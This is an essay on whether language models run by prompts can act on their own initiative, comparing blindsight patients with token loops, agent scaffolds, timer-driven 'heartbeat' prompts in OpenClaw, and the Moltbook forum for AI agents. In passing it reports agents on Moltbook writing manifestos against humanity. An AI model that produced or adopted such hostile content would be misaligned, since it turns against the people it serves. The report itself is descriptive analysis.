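# Whether prompt-driven language models can use information on their own initiative

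## What blindsight patients do only when asked, and what sets a language model running

People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the brain's outer layer, yet they respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. When an experimenter flashes a line in the blind part of their visual field and asks what was there, they answer "nothing". When told to guess anyway, they are right more often than chance would predict. Most accounts add that the patients don't use the information until someone asks for it. Some writers treat the unprompted use of information as a mark of conscious access.

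A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, computes only when other software gives it text. If unprompted use of information is the mark of conscious access, does the way such a program runs rule out its ever showing that mark? The question needs care because the claim that blindsight patients use information from their blind field only when asked has less support than its fame suggests, and because "only when given input" covers several quite different ways of running a model.

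### The patient who does not reach for the water

Most people with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain. Each side processes the opposite half of the visual field, so they are blind in one half and see normally in the other.

The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues introduced the word "blindsight" in 1974 with a study of one man, D.B., who had a lesion in his right primary visual cortex and reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field. Phillips revisits the case in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). The study used forced choice, in which the experimenter shows something in the blind area and the person must pick one of a few possible answers, guessing if need be. D.B. could tell apart lines of different orientation this way, and an X from an O. He spoke of a "feeling" that the figure was jagged or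 smooth.

D.B.'s abilities had narrow limits. When Weiskrantz later tested him with figures whose strokes had matching orientations, he did no better than chance. He could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, or a square from an ordinary rectangle, so he had probably told the earlier figures apart by the direction of their lines, without ever perceiving their shape. Metal clips in his brain prevented anyone from mapping the lesion carefully, so it is unclear how much working cortex he had left.

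Researchers have tested another patient, G.Y., far more often. A traffic accident at the age of eight destroyed nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere, and he recalled walking into lamp-posts as a boy. In 1997 Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a small black circle during one of two 600-millisecond intervals, and G.Y. had to say which interval had contained it. He would have scored 50 percent by guessing. In a condition where he knew in advance where the circle might appear, he scored 98 and 97 percent at two places in his blind field, and he reported awareness on 65 and 62 percent of the trials there. At the first place, he therefore denied awareness on about 35 of every 100 trials but answered at most two of those incorrectly. "Blind" is a loose description of G.Y., since he reported awareness on most trials at both places and said of this condition that he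 was "seeing a lot".

The philosopher Ned Block supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing such results. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), he distinguished phenomenal consciousness (experience itself) from access consciousness (the availability of information for reasoning and for the rational control of speech and action). He added the word "rational" to exclude guesses like D.B.'s. Something about the X evidently influences D.B.'s answer, but D.B. cannot use "there is an X on my left" as a premise, plan around it or mention it to a friend.

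Block sketches how this might come about, using a model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter. In this model, a specialised part of the visual system registers that a line is vertical. Damage has cut the route from there to the executive system, which handles reasoning, report and planned action, so the patient says that he saw nothing. But a direct route to the response system survives, and once the experimenter has narrowed the options to "vertical" and "horizontal", the specialised part can tip the answer one way. Block calls the explanation highly speculative, but it suggests one reason a question might matter so much, which is that it sets up a choice the signal can influence without reaching the executive system.

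He also warned against concluding too much from blindsight. On the usual description, patients lack both experience of and access to information from the blind field, so its failure to guide action cannot show that experience is what makes information usable. It is much safer to treat unprompted use as a sign of access consciousness than as a sign of experience.

The standard example of blindsight patients failing to use information spontaneously comes from the psychologist Anthony Marcel. In a short 1986 commentary on another researcher's survey of unconscious word perception, Marcel wrote that these patients "will make no spontaneous attempt to grasp a glass of water" in the blind field even when thirsty. He didn't mention a specific patient or test in that sentence. Nine years later Block presented it as Marcel's observation, but told readers to grant some "poetic license", since the patients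 appear to lack the form vision to pick out a glass. Phillips calls the example fanciful for the same reason.

Marcel's own later experiments complicate that objection. In *Blindsight and shape perception* (1998), he had two patients grasp objects in the blind field. Before touching an object, both adjusted their hands to its size, shape and orientation with accuracy well above chance. Perhaps such a patient could pick up the glass if someone told him to. But grasping was the assigned task, so the result doesn't show what the two would have done unasked.

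The glass of water example reflects a broader claim that stimuli in the blind field never prompt action by themselves. Phillips finds versions of this claim in Weiskrantz and in the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Victor Lamme. Block had worded it more carefully earlier, in *Evidence against epiphenomenalism* (1991). He imagined patients who had learned to remark, without being asked, that they somehow knew there was a cup on the left although they could not see it, and he observed that nobody had ever reported such a case. He accepted that patients do find out about their blind field by noticing what they feel inclined to guess, but he counted that as conscious reasoning about a guess.

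A lack of reports of spontaneous action is weaker evidence than a negative result. The typical laboratory trial starts with a cue and ends with an answer, so an experimenter who runs only such trials has no way to record an unrequested act. Daily life is not much better as a test, because a thirsty person with one good half-field will use that half to find the water. Even Phillips, who rejects the argument that others base on the claim, grants that blind-field stimuli rarely draw spontaneous responses. That seems a fair statement of the evidence, but "never" would be too strong, since a few patients do appear to act on blind-field stimuli unasked.

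Some researchers, including Phillips, hold that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision that patients are reluctant to call seeing. Others, including Brogaard and Gatzia in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, reply that the better forced-choice tests measure sensitivity separately from any such reluctance, and that whatever awareness remains is not like seeing.

If Phillips is right, the patient may leave the glass untouched because he lacks confidence in a faint signal, and his initiative might be normal. A person who demands strong evidence before saying "I see something" will probably also demand it before reaching for a glass. A result from Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth fits this reading. G.Y. hardly responded in his blind field when they asked him to press a button on seeing something, but he responded to the same stimuli across substantial parts of it when they asked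 him to press on being aware of something.

### How a language model runs

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is all the text available to the model at a given moment: the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own earlier output.

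One run of the computation is a forward pass. The program turns each token of the context into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers transforms these lists one layer after another. Within a layer, the calculation for each token can draw on the tokens before it, so information from an early sentence can affect what happens at the end of the text. The last layer gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of entries or more. If z(i) is the score of token i, then

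p(next token = i | all earlier tokens) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. The formula makes every score positive and scales the results so that they add up to one. Here the forward pass ends. It has produced a probability for each possible next token and has not yet produced a word.

A few lines of ordinary code pick the word in a separate step called sampling. Suppose only three tokens were possible, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The formula gives them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent, and the code draws one at random with those probabilities. Developers can make the top token more or less likely by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the top token's probability in this example rises to about 87 percent. The same weights and context always give the same probabilities, so the draw is the only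 random step.

The software then adds the chosen token to the end of the context and runs another forward pass on the longer text. This is the token loop. For a context of n tokens, x(1) to x(n), the probability of a particular continuation of m tokens is the product of the separate steps:

p(x(n+1), …, x(n+m) | x(1), …, x(n)) = p(x(n+1) | x(1), …, x(n)) × … × p(x(n+m) | x(1), …, x(n+m−1)).

Each factor depends on all the earlier text, including the tokens the loop has just added. A reply of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 passes. After the first pass, the newest token is always one the model generated rather than part of the person's message. Models trained to reason at length may generate many thousands of tokens before the answer the person reads.

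The loop usually ends when the token drawn is a stop token, a special vocabulary entry that marks the end of a reply. Software can also end the loop at a maximum length. A model's output can therefore end the loop but can't start it, since another program has to call the model first.

Nothing happens in the model between calls. The weights stay in memory, and the processors work on other people's requests or stand idle. Software may store intermediate results from earlier passes to avoid repeating the work, but these don't change between calls. When a person writes again, the software includes the earlier conversation in the new context, which makes the model appear to be a continuous partner. Whether the person took three seconds or three weeks to reply makes no difference to the computation unless the software writes the time into the text. A blindsight patient's brain, by contrast, stays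 active between trials, and he can get bored or thirsty while he waits.

Few people now use a model without other software around it. A scaffold is a program that calls the model repeatedly, runs tools for it and stores its memory. In an agent loop, the scaffold calls the model, carries out the action specified in its output, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. For example, someone might type "find out why this test fails". The model outputs a command to run the test, the scaffold runs it and adds the error message to the context, and the model then outputs a command to open a file. This can continue for hours. The person has written six words, and nearly all the later input comes from tools and the model's earlier output. A scaffold can also call the model on a timer, with no new message from anyone.

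### What "on its own initiative" can mean

Self-initiated use is the use of information that no one asked for at that moment. It raises three questions with separate answers: what starts the activity, what selects the information, and where the goal came from.

A dinner guest might walk past the kitchen, sit down at the table and, in the middle of a conversation about holidays, say, "Your stove is on."

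Nobody had asked about the stove, so the guest's remark was not a response to a request. The sight of the glowing ring may have prompted it, which would make the cause an outside event. Or the guest may have paid no attention to the ring at the time and thought of it ten minutes later, with nothing at the table to bring it to mind. That would be an endogenous trigger, a cause inside the system that starts an activity. People call the remark spontaneous in both cases, though the causes are quite different.

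On the way past the kitchen, the guest also saw the tiles, a calendar and a bowl of lemons, and heard the refrigerator. The talk about holidays didn't favour the stove over any of these. Something in the guest picked out the one fact that mattered to the people in the house. If the host had asked, "Did I leave the stove on?", the question would have picked out that fact, and the guest would only have had to recall the answer.

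The guest's goal was presumably to prevent a fire. The guest arrived with that concern rather than getting it from the host. It still has causes, including upbringing and perhaps an earlier accident with a pan, so the question is whether someone else supplied the goal for the occasion, not whether the goal has causes.

Small changes to the story can change some of the answers without changing the others. If the host had said on the way in, "Tell me if anything looks wrong in the kitchen," the goal would have come from the host, but the sight of the ring would still have started the remark, and the guest would still have picked out the stove from everything else in the room. If a smoke alarm had gone off, an outside event would have started the guest's search and narrowed it a good deal, but the concern for the house would still have been the guest's own.

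A forced-choice trial and Marcel's glass of water differ on these same questions. In the trial, the experimenter decides when the patient responds, names the feature that matters ("horizontal or vertical?") and provides the reason for answering. With the glass, the patient has his own goal, because he is thirsty, but nobody tells him when to act or directs him to the left side of the table. He has to both start the action and select the information to act on. If he fails to reach, an observer cannot tell from that alone whether he is unable to begin an action on blind-field information or whether the information never enters the pool from which he selects. It might be neither, if Phillips is right and the patient simply does not believe that anything is there.

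For a language model, the comparable case is a reply that contains something the request did not mention or call for. Suppose a person pastes in a rental contract and asks for a plainer version of the second paragraph. The model provides it and adds that the deposit on page four does not match the one on page one. The person's message started the run but did not point to the deposit, so the selection came from the forward passes, through the weights and the rest of the context. This is unrequested use, meaning that the output uses available information although the request gave no cue to it. It is harder to say where the goal came from. The developer may have trained the model to flag such problems, the standing instructions may include this task, or the goal may be implicit in what anyone who pastes in a rental contract is likely to want.

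## The view that a system run by prompts cannot initiate anything

On one view, a system that does nothing until it receives an input cannot take the initiative, however surprising its output may be. The person who pasted in the rental contract started the run, so the model's response would not count as initiative, even though nothing in the message pointed to the deposit.

The fullest statement of this view is *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, an anonymous manuscript that was under peer review in 2026. Carchidi (2024) made much the same case against language models earlier, in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*. Both papers are about creativity rather than blindsight. They use the word in an old and unusual sense, to mean the ability to say something that fits a situation without being compelled by the situation to say it. This is close to what people usually mean by speaking on one's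 own initiative.

### Speech that no stimulus controls

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes proposed two tests for telling a real person from a machine that looked and moved like one. One was language. He granted that a machine might utter words, even words that corresponded to something acting on its body. But he thought it could never arrange words in enough different ways to reply sensibly to whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest person can. His follower Géraud de Cordemoy went further in 1668. He held that the sign of a mind was speech that had no fixed connection with the speaker's own state or surroundings but still matched the listener's thoughts and gave him new ideas.

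Current chatbots do rather well on Descartes's test as he worded it, since they reply sensibly to most of what people type. The modern argument depends on Cordemoy's demand, which is much harder for them to meet.

The linguist Noam Chomsky brought these observations into modern linguistics. According to Carchidi, Chomsky holds that ordinary human speech has three features: no stimulus in the surroundings controls it, there is no limit to what people can say, and what they say usually fits the occasion. On this view, speech is creative only when it has all three. A random word generator might have only the first two, and a smoke alarm has only the third.

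Chomsky's best-known argument for the first feature comes from his 1959 review of *Verbal Behavior*, in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech through the stimuli that control it. On Skinner's approach, if someone looks at a red chair and says "red", the redness controlled the remark, and if they say "chair", the chair did. Chomsky objected that nobody could have known beforehand which it would be. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response," he wrote, in a passage that *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* quotes. A stimulus that an observer can identify only afterwards can't be used to predict the response. It is also no longer simply a fact about the outside world, because something in the speaker singles it out.

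Someone who thinks that all behaviour has causes could reply that speech has too many causes to trace, like the movements of leaves in the wind. The manuscript's author answers that this assumes what is in dispute, and argues that complexity also fails to explain the third feature. People could say any of an unlimited number of things at any moment, and they regularly pick one that others recognise as fitting. They also stay silent in countless situations that offer plenty to talk about.

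### From needing an input to being impelled

The argument about language models then goes roughly as follows:

1. Human speech is free of identifiable stimuli, yet appropriate to the situation.
2. A language model produces output when it receives an input and at no other time.
3. The output is a function of that input.
4. An observer can therefore identify the controlling stimulus in advance, which nobody can do for a human speaker.
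5. So a model is impelled to act and never inclined to.

The last line uses Chomsky's terms. Someone who is impelled to speak has no alternative, while someone who is inclined to speak might still not do it.

Carchidi supports the second step with three observations. A model that receives an input will produce an output. The output will be a likely continuation of the input. Unless instructed to, the model will not decline to answer, change how it generates text or begin a conversation.

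An obvious objection is that language models often give answers that are both new and apt, which seems to be what Descartes asked for. *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* accepts that the answers are new and attributes this to "productivity", the ability to build new structures out of given elements. The author credits the developers for the answers' aptness. OpenAI described its 2019 model GPT-2 as far from usable in practice. By 2023, its successor GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. The author argues that people shaped the later models until their output suited human purposes, so the output is appropriate only in the sense that a tool functions rather than malfunctions.

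The author applies this view even to an OpenAI model's 2026 disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. The result was new and correct, but the author holds that it was still a function of the model's input, and would be even if something inside the model allowed it to know that the disproof was right.

Agents are a harder case, since they can work for hours after the last human message. The author points out that the whole agent loop of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, begins with a user's prompt. The author also reviews a catalogue of eighteen agent designs and finds a human goal behind every one, including a "proactive goal creator" that uses data from its surroundings to anticipate what the user will want. The trigger can be something other than a person's message, such as movement in front of a camera, and the action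 may come much later. The author concludes that an agent's output still depends on input, even when more time passes between them, and says the same of the agents that post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

### The brain at rest

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache make a similar point, starting from the global neuronal workspace theory, which they helped to develop. According to this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain selects it and broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. In 2026 Anthropic researchers reported something resembling such a workspace in the company's model Claude. What they called the J-space consists of the internal representations that the model is disposed to put into words. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache welcome the finding as a landmark but also list ways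 the model differs from a brain.

Dehaene and Naccache say one "key" difference between language models and the brain is that the models largely lack autonomous activity. In the brain, signals loop among areas of the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, and these loops keep the workspace active. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, sends information in one direction from the first layer to the last, and they conclude that it works only in a "reactive mode". A resting brain also produces characteristic patterns of spontaneous activity, which sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury disrupt. Researchers use these patterns as signs of consciousness, and a model with no activity of its own at rest cannot reproduce them.

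Dehaene and Naccache then add two points that soften the contrast. First, the layers of a transformer carry out steps one after another, for example in mental arithmetic, so the network's depth may partly play the role that time plays in the brain. Several researchers have suggested that a stack of layers is equivalent to a network with loops. Second, as long as the software lets a model continue, each new token connects its present representations with past and future ones. When the Anthropic researchers asked the model to talk to itself, it produced a stream of words that Dehaene and Naccache cautiously compare to mind wandering.

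Neither point shows that a model can start a process without a prompt. A stack of layers can stand in for a process that unfolds over time, but it still needs an input. The token loop can keep itself going, but someone had to ask the model to talk to itself. The two points do weaken the idea that a model only ever reacts to new outside input. A few thousand tokens into such a monologue, nearly everything the next forward pass processes is the model's own earlier output.

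It is also doubtful that blindsight patients lack spontaneous activity. If G.Y. failed to use information from his blind field unasked, the cause was presumably something about that information, since a general lack of spontaneous activity would also have affected how he used the other half of his vision. Dehaene and Naccache have found a real difference between brains and transformers, but it is not the deficit in blindsight. They don't treat it as decisive, since they think Claude has many of the ingredients that, on their kind of theory, point to some degree of consciousness.

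### What an input leaves open

The weakest link in the philosophical argument is the move from needing an input to being a function of it. Suppose y is a model's whole reply. Then

y = f(w, x, r),

where w stands for the weights, x for everything in the context at the start, and r for the random draws that pick the tokens. The reply is a function of x alone only if w and r stay fixed. With different weights, the same request about the rental contract might produce a plainer second paragraph and no mention of the deposit. The two models would have had the same input, so the input could not explain why one of them brought up the deposit and the other didn't.

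A system can need an input to run even if that input has no influence on what it produces. For example, a program could wait for someone to type something, then print the same poem whatever they typed. Its output is mathematically a constant function of the input, but the input doesn't explain why the program printed that poem rather than another.

A language model's output depends heavily on its prompt, but the prompt may not explain that output. Mathematicians had known Erdős's problem for decades before an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The statement of the problem therefore does little to explain the disproof, even if the model would have produced nothing without it.

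The claim that an observer can identify the stimulus in advance has a similar weakness. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* points out that anyone can predict that a model will respond to an input, without knowing the mood of the person typing or what the message is about. But this predicts only that there will be output, not what it will be. We can predict much the same about people, since a colleague who is asked where the stapler is will almost certainly say something. Chomsky's complaint against Skinner was about why a speaker said one thing and not another.

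Someone trying to explain what an agent does is often in a position close to the one Chomsky described. Suppose an agent has been looking for a software fault for three hours, and its four hundredth command opens an old configuration file. A reader of the log may well find a line in an earlier error message that explains the choice. But the log has thousands of lines, and the reader knows which one mattered only after seeing the command.

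Carchidi runs into the same difficulty when he writes that "internal and external stimuli" together control a model, and gives programming instructions as an example of an internal stimulus. This makes the argument harder to refute, because a model's output always depends on some combination of its programming and its input. But it also stretches the word "stimulus" to cover the inside of the system, which is what Chomsky accused Skinner of doing.

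A defender could say that the comparison with people is still unfair, because an engineer with the weights, the context and the random draws could work out a model's reply exactly, and nobody can do anything like that for a human speaker. This is correct and important, but it concerns how completely people can explain the system. The prompt is only a small part of the complete explanation, which also includes billions of weights.

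The second step of the argument still holds. A person in a quiet room can start talking, but a model cannot do so until other software calls it. Once called, it can do something a little like declining to talk, since the first token it generates may be the stop token, which leaves the reply empty.

### Triggers and structures

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes, which helps show how much of a reply the prompt accounts for. A triggering cause starts a process, while a structuring cause is responsible for the system being arranged so that this trigger leads to that result. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), he gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and programming are why it moves the cursor instead of, say, changing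 the volume.

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with an example. You are sitting in a friend's house on a warm day when the garage door suddenly opens. The rising temperature has bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. This is the triggering explanation. It could include every physical detail and still leave out what most visitors would want to know, which is why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the open door cools the house or lets the dog out in hot weather, or perhaps your friend did it as a joke.

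In the rental contract example, the user's message triggers the whole reply. It explains why the model ran at that moment and why there is a plainer second paragraph. The training that set the weights mostly explains why a request for plainer wording leads this system to warn about two deposit figures that don't match, and the developer's standing instructions may also play a part. The contract matters too, since without the two figures there would have been nothing to notice. The user supplied the contract but did not ask about page four.

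Which cause counts as the trigger depends on the effect being explained. Ludwig (1993) argues in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that something is a structuring cause only relative to a type of effect and background conditions. In a 500-token reply, the trigger for the last forward pass is the arrival of token 499. By then the user's message is one of the standing conditions that shape how the model responds to that token. The claim that the prompt "causes the output" does not distinguish between these two roles.

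Dretske also held that a movement counts as an animal's behaviour when its immediate cause lies inside the animal. If an experimenter picks up a rat's paw and presses a lever with it, the press is not the rat's behaviour. It is the rat's behaviour if the rat presses the lever when a light comes on because it has learned that this brings food, even though the light triggered the press. By the same reasoning, the fact that a prompt triggers a reply doesn't show that the reply is merely an effect of the prompt.

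But the distinction between triggering and structuring causes does not by itself show that models have initiative. A garage door's movement has a structuring cause too, and no one credits the door with initiative. Even a rat does not show much initiative when it presses a lever at a signal. Lockery and Stich note that a person arranged the thermostat for a purpose, whereas the rat's inner connections formed through its own history of rewards. Language models fall somewhere between the two. No engineer connected mismatched deposits to warnings by hand, but engineers did choose the training that made such warnings likely. Identifying what triggers an act does not settle whether a system needs its own norms for the act to be its own. That question is about where the system's goals come from.

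Dretske also wanted to use the distinction to show how beliefs can explain behaviour in a world of physical causes. Ludwig argues that it fails to show this, because no belief has a fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who believes you have insulted him may return the insult, hit you, plan your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. This objection doesn't undermine the difference between triggers and structures. If anything, it strengthens the case against treating a prompt as a controlling stimulus, since a prompt's effect also depends on the rest of the context and on the weights.

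### Chance and causes

Carchidi argues that random sampling does not free a model from its input, although it means that the prompt does not strictly determine the words, even for a single model. He writes that a developer can have the software occasionally choose the second or third most likely token, but the model remains bound to stimuli. The later manuscript makes a similar argument against the suggestion that an agent could start from a random input. It argues that someone would have to show that the resulting behaviour was intentional and appropriate as well as detached from stimuli, and that acting at random does not show intention or appropriateness.

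Proponents of this view are right that randomness alone is not initiative. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to speak is no more spontaneous than someone who speaks because they have noticed something. If randomness were the source of initiative, a developer could give a model initiative or remove it by changing the sampling temperature.

Still, sampling mostly picks among continuations that make sense, so it is more than noise. Carchidi quotes the philosopher John Collins, who says that human speakers seem to have "harnessed randomness" in a meaningful way. Taken literally, this describes a language model at least as well as it describes a person. Carchidi would reply that it fits the model only functionally, but then the objection would no longer be about stimuli.

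The deepest problem is that the meaning of "stimulus-free" is unclear. According to a footnote in *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'*, Chomsky uses it to mean "uncaused". Carchidi writes, more mildly, that stimuli elicit what people say without causing it, a difference he calls subtle. If he means that a stimulus can help bring about a remark without determining its content, then prompts often help bring about replies in the same way. If the word means "uncaused", every model fails the test, because engineers can trace each output to its causes. But people would pass only as long as neuroscientists had not fully explained their speech, so the test would exclude any system that science can explain.

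The manuscript anticipates part of this and does not claim that human speech is beyond science. It says that an explanation is possible, though it may never be found and may not fit present ideas about causes. This position is reasonable, but it makes the contrast between people and models provisional. If researchers one day worked out exactly why the dinner guest mentioned the stove, it would be odd to conclude that the guest had shown no initiative.

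The blindsight debate does not depend on uncaused behaviour either. A thirsty man with normal sight reaches for a glass of water because he is thirsty and can see the glass. His reach would not count as "stimulus-free" on the strict reading, yet it is what Marcel said a blindsight patient would not attempt.

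## The view that loops and scaffolds supply the initiative

Plaat and colleagues (2025), in a survey that *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* quotes, call language models passive because they produce output only in response to an input, but credit agents with "a degree of autonomy". The idea is that something other than a person can call the model, such as a token the model has just produced, the result of a command, or a clock. Any of these can belong to the same system as the model, in which case the system might start things even though the model inside it can't.

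### One prompt, five thousand passes

Suppose a model answers a prompt with 5,000 tokens, counting the stop token. At one forward pass per token, the answer takes 5,000 passes. The prompt sets off the first, and tokens the model produced set off the other 4,999.

By the last pass, the context contains 200 tokens from the person and 4,999 from the model, so the person wrote less than 4 percent of it.

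These numbers show what triggers each pass, but they don't measure how much the prompt influences it. If a person asks how tides work, the prompt still influences the end of the answer, since the final paragraph will also be about tides.

The token loop does let a model use information that nobody has asked about. Two thousand tokens into a long calculation, for example, the model may go back and correct a wrong sign in an early line that the person never mentioned.

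### Tools and saved notes

An agent loop adds the results of actions. In outline, the scaffold runs something like this:

```
context = instructions + saved notes + request
repeat:
    output  = model(context)         # a whole token loop
    context = context + output
    if output contains no action: stop
    result  = carry out the action   # run a command, save a note
    context = context + result
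```

The person's request appears only in the first line, next to notes saved from earlier sessions. The notes are stored in a file, so they remain after a session ends and its context disappears. A note that an agent saved on Monday can affect its answer to an unrelated request on Thursday.

In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built an elaborate scaffold that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) use as their main example in *A Case for AI Consciousness*. GPT-3.5 controlled the characters in a simulated town called Smallville. For each character, the scaffold kept a "memory stream" of observations, beliefs and plans, each stored with the time and an importance score from the model. When a character had to act, a retrieval function ranked the memories by a weighted sum of importance, recency and relevance to the situation, and only the top entries went into the model's context. The scaffold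 also had the model ask and answer questions about a character's recent experiences, and it saved the answers as new memories. At the end of each day, the model wrote the character's plan for the next day at the scaffold's prompting.

Fixed code, rather than a person, requested each of the characters' plans every evening, so both their memories and a schedule shaped their days.

### The heartbeat

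A heartbeat prompts the model on a timer, so no new request is needed. In OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on the user's own computer, the timer sends the model a fixed message every 30 minutes by default, formatted as a message from the user. The message instructs the model to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md, if there is one, and follow it strictly. The model is also told not to revive old tasks from earlier chats, and to reply "HEARTBEAT_OK" if nothing needs attention.

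HEARTBEAT.md is a short checklist in ordinary English. One example in the documentation starts by checking the user's inboxes for anything urgent. If the model replies "HEARTBEAT_OK" with no more than 300 other characters, the software discards the reply. Otherwise it can send the reply as an alert, if the user has chosen where alerts should go. The chat history in OpenClaw's own interface hides the timer's messages, so a user might see "Your flight tomorrow now leaves at six" appear in a chat that has been silent all day, with no sign of what triggered it.

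The software also handles some heartbeats without the model. If HEARTBEAT.md contains only headings and blank lines, OpenClaw skips the call to save money. It also skips the call if the file lists tasks with their own intervals and none is due. If the file doesn't exist, the call goes ahead and, according to the documentation, "the model decides what to do". The user's screen looks the same whether the model ran and found nothing urgent or never ran.

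Another agent program, Hermes, has a similar feature. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* gives the example of an instruction to check a software deployment every ten minutes. Hermes inserts the instruction as an ordinary user message, and only when the conversation is idle. In both programs, the model receives the heartbeat as another prompt.

### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, made heartbeats famous. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Agents discussed whether they were conscious, founded a religion with crustacean symbols and wrote manifestos against humanity.

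Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, and their heartbeats brought them back to the forum. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), a person installed a file of instructions that told the agent to add Moltbook to its HEARTBEAT.md. The agent then fetched further steps from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carried them out, though other accounts put the interval at about four hours. The instructions urged agents to "be the friend who shows up". A person also had to verify each agent by email and with a post on X.

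The security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed. The agent count is also unreliable. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that one researcher showed a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. A security hole also let people post directly under any agent's name.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to tell which agents people were directing. A heartbeat should produce fairly even gaps between posts, and a person who steps in will make them less even. Li calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but give 1.3. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and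 those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

Li classified 15.3 percent of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and 29.9 percent as mixed. Li also traced six viral phenomena and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human prompting, one came from the platform's design, and one was mixed.

Li was able to check the method because Moltbook shut down for 44 hours after the security breach, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. About 88 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, far above the share of such accounts overall. This fits the idea that irregular accounts had attentive owners. But promotional content and the owner's profile, which Li also expected to be signs of human direction, had no significant relation to timing.

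Regularity is also an unreliable sign of autonomy. Suppose the software calls an agent every four hours and the agent posts at half of those calls, at random. Its coefficient will approach the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, which puts it in the mixed group although nobody has interfered. An agent with a fixed chance of posting at each call can't exceed 1.0 in the long run, but one that posts in bursts when a subject comes up could do so without any human help. "Autonomous" in Li's sense means that no person seems to have intervened, not that the agent chose when to post, and the agents that post most regularly are the ones most obviously running on a schedule.

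A heartbeat's instructions can also leave an agent very little to choose. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook for a week, with a session every 20 minutes. In every session, the agents had to follow the same seven steps in order, starting with checking notifications and replying to any comments on their posts.

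Heartbeats could in principle let an agent act without supervision. However, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of OpenClaw agents outside Moltbook, found that a person had helped with most apparently autonomous actions, for instance by restarting a failed job or telling the agent to check its email. After the researchers fixed their setup, they saw no autonomous routines that the operators had not explicitly requested.

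Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents act on their own initiative. It does show that a timer and a page of instructions can keep tens of thousands of agents active without new messages from their owners, and that outsiders find it hard to distinguish this activity from initiative.

### How a scaffold could bring information forward

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a scaffold can change what kind of system a language model belongs to, and their argument doesn't depend on what happened on any forum. They write about consciousness, not initiative, but part of their design concerns how a fact can surface when nobody has asked for it.

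They derive four conditions for consciousness from global workspace theory. First, a system needs specialised modules that work in parallel. Second, the modules' contents must compete to get through a bottleneck into a workspace, and the outcome must depend on both the modules and what the workspace already contains. Third, the workspace must maintain and rework these contents, including by making them more coherent. Fourth, it must broadcast the results back to enough of the modules.

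The Smallville characters do not meet this standard. Everything they observe goes straight into the memory stream without competing for entry, and it is unclear whether they have separate modules. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose a redesign with one module for perception, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans. A "competition function" picks 50 items from these modules as the only candidates for the workspace. Ten are the most salient perceptions, and the other 40 are the beliefs, desires and plans that score highest on importance, recency and relevance.

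Suppose an agent is in the position of the dinner guest who remembers the stove, and each of the three scores runs from 0 to 1 and counts equally. During the talk about holidays, the belief that the stove is on might score 0.9 for importance, 0.8 for recency and 0.1 for relevance, a total of 1.8. An old memory of a beach might score 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, a total of 1.3. The belief about the stove ranks higher even though the beach memory is more relevant to the conversation and no one has asked about the kitchen.

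These changes are all in the scaffold and require no retraining of the language model, which is why the two philosophers call them technically trivial. If they are right about the theory, a few pages of ordinary code could be enough to give a system a workspace.

The design is better at selecting information than at starting anything. In their description, software calls the competition function "periodically", so a clock still triggers it, and the stove can win only when the competition runs.

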